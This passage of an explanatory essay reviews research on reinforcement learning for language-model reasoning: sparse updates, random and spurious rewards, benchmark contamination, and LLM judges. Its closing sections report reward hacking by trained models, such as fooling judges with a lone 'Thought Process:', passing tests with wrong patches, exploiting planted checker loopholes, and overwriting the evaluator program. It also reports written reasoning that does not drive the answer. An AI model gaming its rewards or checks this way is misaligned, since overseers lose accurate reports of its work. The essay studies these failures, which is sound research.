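At 32 billion parameters, ReasonMaxxer scored 11.7% on AIME 2024 and the two RL models 6.7% each, but DeepSeek reported 47.0% after its own long RL run from the same base model. Akgül and colleagues may also have handicapped some of the RL models by giving every model in a family the same prompt, regardless of the prompt used in its training. One RL version of Qwen3-4B scored 75% on MATH-500 but only 5% on AMC, a competition easier than AIME, while its base model scored 22% on AMC. Something other than mathematical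 ability probably explains that result. ReasonMaxxer has therefore matched certain public models only in mathematics and under one set of test conditions.

Calling ReasonMaxxer free of RL also overstates its difference from RL. It uses the same right-or-wrong rewards and advantages as GRPO. Without the push away from wrong answers, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gained half as much on MATH-500. ReasonMaxxer does leave out repeated sampling from the model as it improves. The result suggests that modest gains don't require this repeated sampling. Long runs may depend on it, since a problem the base model always fails can contribute to training only after the model has improved.

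### Few parameters, or small changes to many

The change also looks small when measured by how many parameters RL alters. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the parameters of public models before and after RL. Only 5% to 30% had changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% or more. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% stayed the same. When they repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

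The 14% of parameters that changed in R1-Zero still amount to about 94 billion. The changes were spread over nearly all layers and were close to full rank, which means they could not be written as combinations of a few simple patterns.

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the parameters. Most developers use a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the format rounds away any single update smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter. A parameter of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format and found that 36% to 92% of parameters stayed the same after RL. When they raised the learning rate, which makes every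 update larger, most of the sparsity disappeared. They don't think rounding fully explains the sparsity, because separate RL runs from one model tended to change the same parameters, even with different data and algorithms. In their account, the structure left by pretraining directs the visible changes to particular parts of the model.

Updates also tend to be less sparse in longer training runs. In the table by Zhu and colleagues, the second version of ProRL, which was trained for an unusually long time, had the smallest share of unchanged parameters. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise reports that RL changes more parameters as training continues.

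Rank is another measure of how simple the change is. Training adds a matrix of changes to each of the network's weight matrices, and any such matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, each the product of two vectors. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, one piece takes 8,000 numbers to describe, while the full matrix takes 16 million. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, build on an earlier finding that the largest piece alone, scaled up to the size of the whole change, gives almost the full improvement in reasoning. In their own runs, they discarded all but this piece every ten steps. Compared with ordinary RL, the model received much less reward on the training problems but did almost as well on new ones, so part of what ordinary RL had learned was specific to the training set.

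The largest piece accounts for little of the total change, so the whole change isn't rank-1, and the piece has no noticeable effect until someone scales it up. Keeping only that piece also made most of the models worse at other tasks. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, accuracy on following instructions fell from 53% to 47%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the remaining pieces preserve the model's other abilities. Enlarging a single piece may instead have caused the decline, and their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

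Small adapters provide cleaner evidence because they require no rescaling. Akgül and colleagues trained one with 688,000 parameters, 0.04% of the model's total, to imitate an RL version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the adapter, the model scored 48.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.2% for the RL version and 23.3% for the base model. This shows that a tiny change can produce nearly the same gain as RL, but not that RL could have found that change. On that point, Ye and colleagues cite work by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which RL with small adapters did as well as RL on all parameters.

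### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab explain this with information theory. A reward that says only whether an answer is right carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in one reward is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, about 0.08 bits at 1%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. The average falls because an expected failure provides almost no information.

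Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 460 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 responses to each problem. This produced 471,040 rewards, which carried at most one bit each, or about 59 kilobytes in total. Even the 688,000-parameter adapter, stored at 16 bits per parameter, can hold more than 20 times that much, so it is unsurprising that small adapters suffice.

A written solution can carry far more information. If each of its 1,000 tokens gives the model half a bit of new information on average, it contains 500 bits, though many of them concern wording. This may partly explain why DeepSeek got better results from a 32-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on R1's responses than by training it with RL.

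The bound on how much information rewards can give a model about its tasks does not limit how much the model can improve. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of a million, and if that behaviour reliably solves a whole class of problems, accuracy can jump. AlphaGo improved greatly when it learned from wins and losses, which gave it only one bit per game. A language model may already have most of what it needs for a proof in its parameters, and a few bits can determine whether it uses that knowledge. The bound also does not show that the model could in practice have found a solution before reinforcement learning, since the solution may require combining familiar steps in a way the model would otherwise almost never try.

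### Why a sparse change can have a large effect

Replacing a token changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow it. In Zhang's experiment, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens. When about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, the average rose to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. The base model wrote the other 96%, but the borrowed tokens had greatly changed the text it was continuing.

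The finding that RL promotes tokens from the base model's top five can mislead for the same reason. A mixed response contains about 250 replacements. If the base model would have chosen each of those tokens 20% of the time, each would be an ordinary choice, but the model would make all 250 only about once in $10^{175}$ attempts. Most of the replacements are interchangeable wording, so the chance of finding some correct solution is far higher, and the base model did solve 62% of the problems within 256 attempts. How rare a solution is depends on how many of the choices matter, which can't be determined by counting replaced tokens.

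RL changes these models only slightly, in that it replaces few of their first-choice tokens, usually with tokens to which they already gave a high probability, and a small adapter can hold the result. The effect on performance can still be large, since those few replacements nearly doubled the success rate on AIME. It is uncertain whether the change to the model is also small in larger models or after longer training. The token comparisons by Zhang and by Akgül cover models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the studies of parameters suggest that longer training changes more.

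## Whether the rewards had to be true and the tasks interactive

If RL only has to change a few of a model's choices, it may not need a true reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards, some deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
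| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| That most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The result seemed to refute Karpathy's argument that large gains depend on true rewards. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain from a correct checker.

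The false rewards did much worse on newer problems. On AIME 2024, rewarding at random by coin toss and rewarding wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with false rewards, while correct rewards improved OLMo 2 significantly.

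### How a coin toss can raise a score

With random rewards, correct and incorrect responses both have an expected advantage of zero in GRPO. This holds even if most rewarded responses are correct, because most penalised ones are then correct too. Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to clipping, which lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. They argue that, over many random updates, this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably, though some runs improved or worsened by chance.

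Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code, although the model couldn't run it and generated the output itself. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with false rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose too. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 22 points.

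Code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before, though less on harder tests.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Peter Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation. They bound the size of clipping's effect and conclude that it gives the model no useful signal. In their account, clipping makes responses more predictable, which isn't enough to improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, but cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which such rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

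*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that contained a general instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The gain depended on the instruction, and the pattern also appeared in Qwen and Llama models. Random rewards can therefore improve models other than Qwen, but the mechanism is still in dispute.

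### One training problem

Yiping Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the reward but removed almost all the data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%.

The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Pressure is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the numbers lead to

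$$V=\sqrt[3]{2048}\approx 12.7.$$

The answer key gives 12.8, but 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts, which the checker rejected, and 12.8 in 6%. The model had little mathematics to learn from this problem.

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but average accuracy on six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Training could continue because each step used 128 groups of 8 responses, and at 99% accuracy about ten of those groups would still contain a mistake and produce an update. Eventually the model's reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish, but its reasoning on test problems stayed readable.

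Training on many other problems worked nearly as well, except those on which the model hardly ever earned a reward. Yiping Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from some problems to better answer formatting, which they found also accounted for a large part of the gain from the full dataset. Training the model only to produce more varied output, with no reward for answers, raised its MATH-500 score by 27 points.

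Training for less varied output can also work. *Mirage or Method?* (Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training raised a related 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 40.8% to 70.8%. If training in opposite directions helps by similar amounts, the models were probably performing well below their existing ability before training.

The choice of starting score therefore matters a lot. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that RL papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, report lower scores for models before RL training than official releases or standardised tests do. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless filler text in the prompt could greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. Karan and Du found that lowering the sampling temperature had a similar effect on the same model.

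### Memorised answers or familiar tasks

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems from a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

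*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that false rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

To rule out memorization, Mingqi Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged it. They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than Qwen's skill at mathematics. That conclusion is too strong, because their problems require long decimal calculations (one answer is 8586.00036544592), and a model can be good at competition mathematics without being good at these.

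*Mirage or Method?*, which Haoze Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, tests the two explanations on more kinds of task. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic, using pass@k before training to judge how familiar each model was with each task. In one category, Operation, models apply newly defined operations. Both models often solved these problems within several attempts, but neither could complete any of the truncated problems exactly, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their success.

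| Model and test | Before | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

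False rewards helped both models on Operation, so they can help without contamination. They mostly didn't help on SynLogic, where the models rarely succeeded before training and correct rewards made the largest relative difference. The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards added almost nine points to Qwen's SynLogic score, and rewarding wrong answers made both models worse at another category where Haoze Wu and colleagues considered them strong.

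The other shortcuts also depended on the model being familiar with the task. Training Qwen on one selected mathematics problem brought it to 65.2% on MATH-500, but training on one logic problem left its SynLogic score at 0.8%. Even when the model could sometimes solve the single puzzle, it improved only on puzzles of the same type. Learning only from failed attempts worked almost as well on mathematics as ordinary RL did. On SynLogic it gave no improvement, while learning only from successes raised the score to 24.8%. Suppressing wrong answers helps if the model already has good alternatives, but on an unfamiliar task its alternatives are mostly wrong too.

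False rewards can thus bring out habits, formats and perhaps memorised answers that a model already favours, but they don't provide information about which of two unfamiliar approaches is right. This limits what Shao's results imply for Karpathy's argument, because Karpathy expected true rewards to matter most for hard problem solving. Claims for a new training method are also weaker if they rest on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 scores, since random rewards raise those scores by 21 points.

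### How accurate a reward must be

A reward can be wrong quite often and still teach the right thing. Suppose a checker accepts a share $a$ of incorrect responses and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones, at random. A correct response then earns an average reward of $1-b$ and an incorrect one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J=1-a-b.$$

Learning should slow as $J$ falls, stop at zero and go in the wrong direction below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports experiments that roughly fit this prediction. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives $J=0.2$, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. When they reversed 50%, which gives $J=0$, it learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

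Errors of this kind are relatively harmless because the model can't learn to cause them. A response that gets a reward by luck is no more likely to get one next time. But if the checker makes the same mistake whenever a response has a particular feature, the model can learn to produce that feature.

### Single answers and long tasks

Reasoning models made their first large gains without interacting with an environment. R1-Zero answered each training problem in a single response, and even on programming problems, the tests ran only after it had finished. The gains OpenAI announced for o1 were also mostly on problems where one response is enough.

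Tasks with many steps later became a larger part of training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, February 2026) quoted Chetan Rane, a head of product at Scale AI, as saying that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale builds environments such as simulated banking websites, in which a model has to work out how to complete a task. The company sells this work, so the figure is better evidence of what its customers were buying than of how much their models learned.

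Lambert's slides include Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts from one day of training.

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Using tools | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

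Long tasks aren't always interactive. A competitive programming problem takes 34 minutes in a single turn, while a typical tool-use task takes 13 turns and about a third of the time.

Interaction does make RL harder, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in the ten-step chains of operations. If each of 249 turns has a 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, the model succeeds in about three of every million attempts. If the chance is 1%, it succeeds in about 8% of attempts. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but it helps explain why developers needed capable models before they could train on such tasks. When an attempt succeeds, standard GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, including tokens from useless turns.

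Interactive environments were therefore unnecessary for the 2024 and 2025 breakthrough in mathematics. They have a clearer purpose in tasks such as repairing a large program or using a website, where the model has to respond to the results of its earlier actions. The growth in spending on environments doesn't show how much better they work than training on single answers with the same compute.

### Grading work that has no answer key

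Karpathy considered open-ended tasks the main obstacle, and developers now often train on them with a language model as the grader. Lambert says modern RL environments rely heavily on such graders when no program can check the result.

A common method is to grade by rubric. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria with weights $w_i$. A judge model then decides whether the response meets each criterion, giving a score $s_i$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is

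$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give five points for advising urgent care, three for listing warning signs and two for plain language. A response that advises urgent care in plain language but lists no warning signs earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Judging each criterion separately is easier than deciding which of two whole responses is better. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the criteria can be wrong as well as the judge's verdicts. In this example, a response could meet all three criteria and still recommend a dangerous drug.

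Some of the best evidence about judges comes from mathematics, where researchers can count the judges' mistakes. On MATH-500, a language-model judge in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. By the formula above, the judge's signal was a little more than half as strong as the checker's ($J=0.50$ against 0.90).

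The more serious problem is that models can learn which responses fool the judge. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon, or a phrase such as "Thought Process:" with no solution after it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became that phrase. Using a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because the judges' mistakes overlap. In the survey, nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

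Judges can also become less reliable as the model they grade improves. One judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Rubrics thus share some of the difficulty that reward models had in RLHF.

### Whether gains carry over to uncheckable tasks

Developers could avoid much of this if training on checkable tasks also improved open-ended work. The training stages of DeepSeek's R1 offer some indirect evidence. RL on reasoning tasks raised the model's win rate on general requests by about 6 points, while the final round of RL, which also used reward models, raised it by more than 25. Reasoning training helped a little, but direct training on general requests seems to have helped much more. The comparison probably overstates the final round's advantage, because the test also relies on a language model's preferences. People's mixed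 ratings of o1-preview's writing also suggest that reasoning training does little for open-ended work.

Even when both tasks are checkable, training on one has uneven effects on the other. Yiping Wang and colleagues tested their mathematics models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Training on one mathematics problem raised the score from 48.0% to as much as 55.8%, but training on 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. In *Mirage or Method?*, training Qwen on logic puzzles raised its score on BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 45.2% to 62.7%, but only from 1.2% to 6.8% on a much harder version.

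Rane said that with RL in environments, "some amount of generalization happens", but that there are "fundamental limitations". Kantrowitz expects AI companies' models to diverge as each company chooses which activities to train. If so, developers may have to build separate environments and graders for many kinds of work, and a reliable reward for mathematics would remove less of Karpathy's obstacle than one might hope.

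Karpathy had become more doubtful about RL by 2025, even though reasoning models had done well with the kind of reward he had asked for. The Decoder reports that he called RL's reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and thought them poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. He still considered RL better than supervised fine-tuning and expected its use to grow. He hoped environments would let models learn from the consequences of their actions, but thought breakthroughs would need other ways of learning, such as storing lessons as text the model can consult instead of changing its parameters.

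His hopes for environments are in tension with his doubts about rewards. An environment gives a checker more to examine, but someone still has to decide what counts as success.

### Gaming a checker

Most checkers for language models are easier to cheat than the rules of Go. Unit tests check only some of what a program should do. In one audit in the survey, for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Similarly, a proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

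Egashira and colleagues tested when such gaps matter by building them into arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it accepted any response beginning with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. If a trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it. The damage depended on how often the model used the trick before training and how much extra reward the trick earned. RL selects cheating in the same way as good reasoning, so a model can more easily learn a trick it already produces occasionally.

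Models also find gaps that nobody planted. On a logic benchmark that checked only the predicted labels, some trained models listed the labels instead of finding the rule behind them. In another experiment in the survey, a model that could overwrite the program evaluating it ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Some gaps have smaller effects. In one training run, incomplete unit tests raised the reward by eight points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged.

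Cheating can also distort measurements of finished models. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating.

### Correct answers with poor reasoning

A checker that never accepts a wrong answer can still reward bad reasoning, as Wen and colleagues saw in their own training run. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to check the reasoning behind correct answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flaws in 26% of cases. It proposes discarding the worst half of the correct responses, as ranked by a second model that scores each step. This removed 66% of the flawed responses, modestly better than the 50% expected from discarding half at random.

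Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the model used its reasoning at all. They cut the reasoning short after each token and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives its final answer after $k$ of $T$ tokens, their measure of the reasoning's importance is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

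where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. For a second measure, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, with and without the question. If that model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

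One study used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but the model's written reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 tasks and less sufficient for reaching it on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the model probably didn't need written reasoning there. Larger models may depend on it more when solving harder problems.

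A small amount of fine-tuning on good reasoning before RL improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without reducing accuracy. But the sufficiency measure relies on another model's answers, so longer training could teach a model to game it too.
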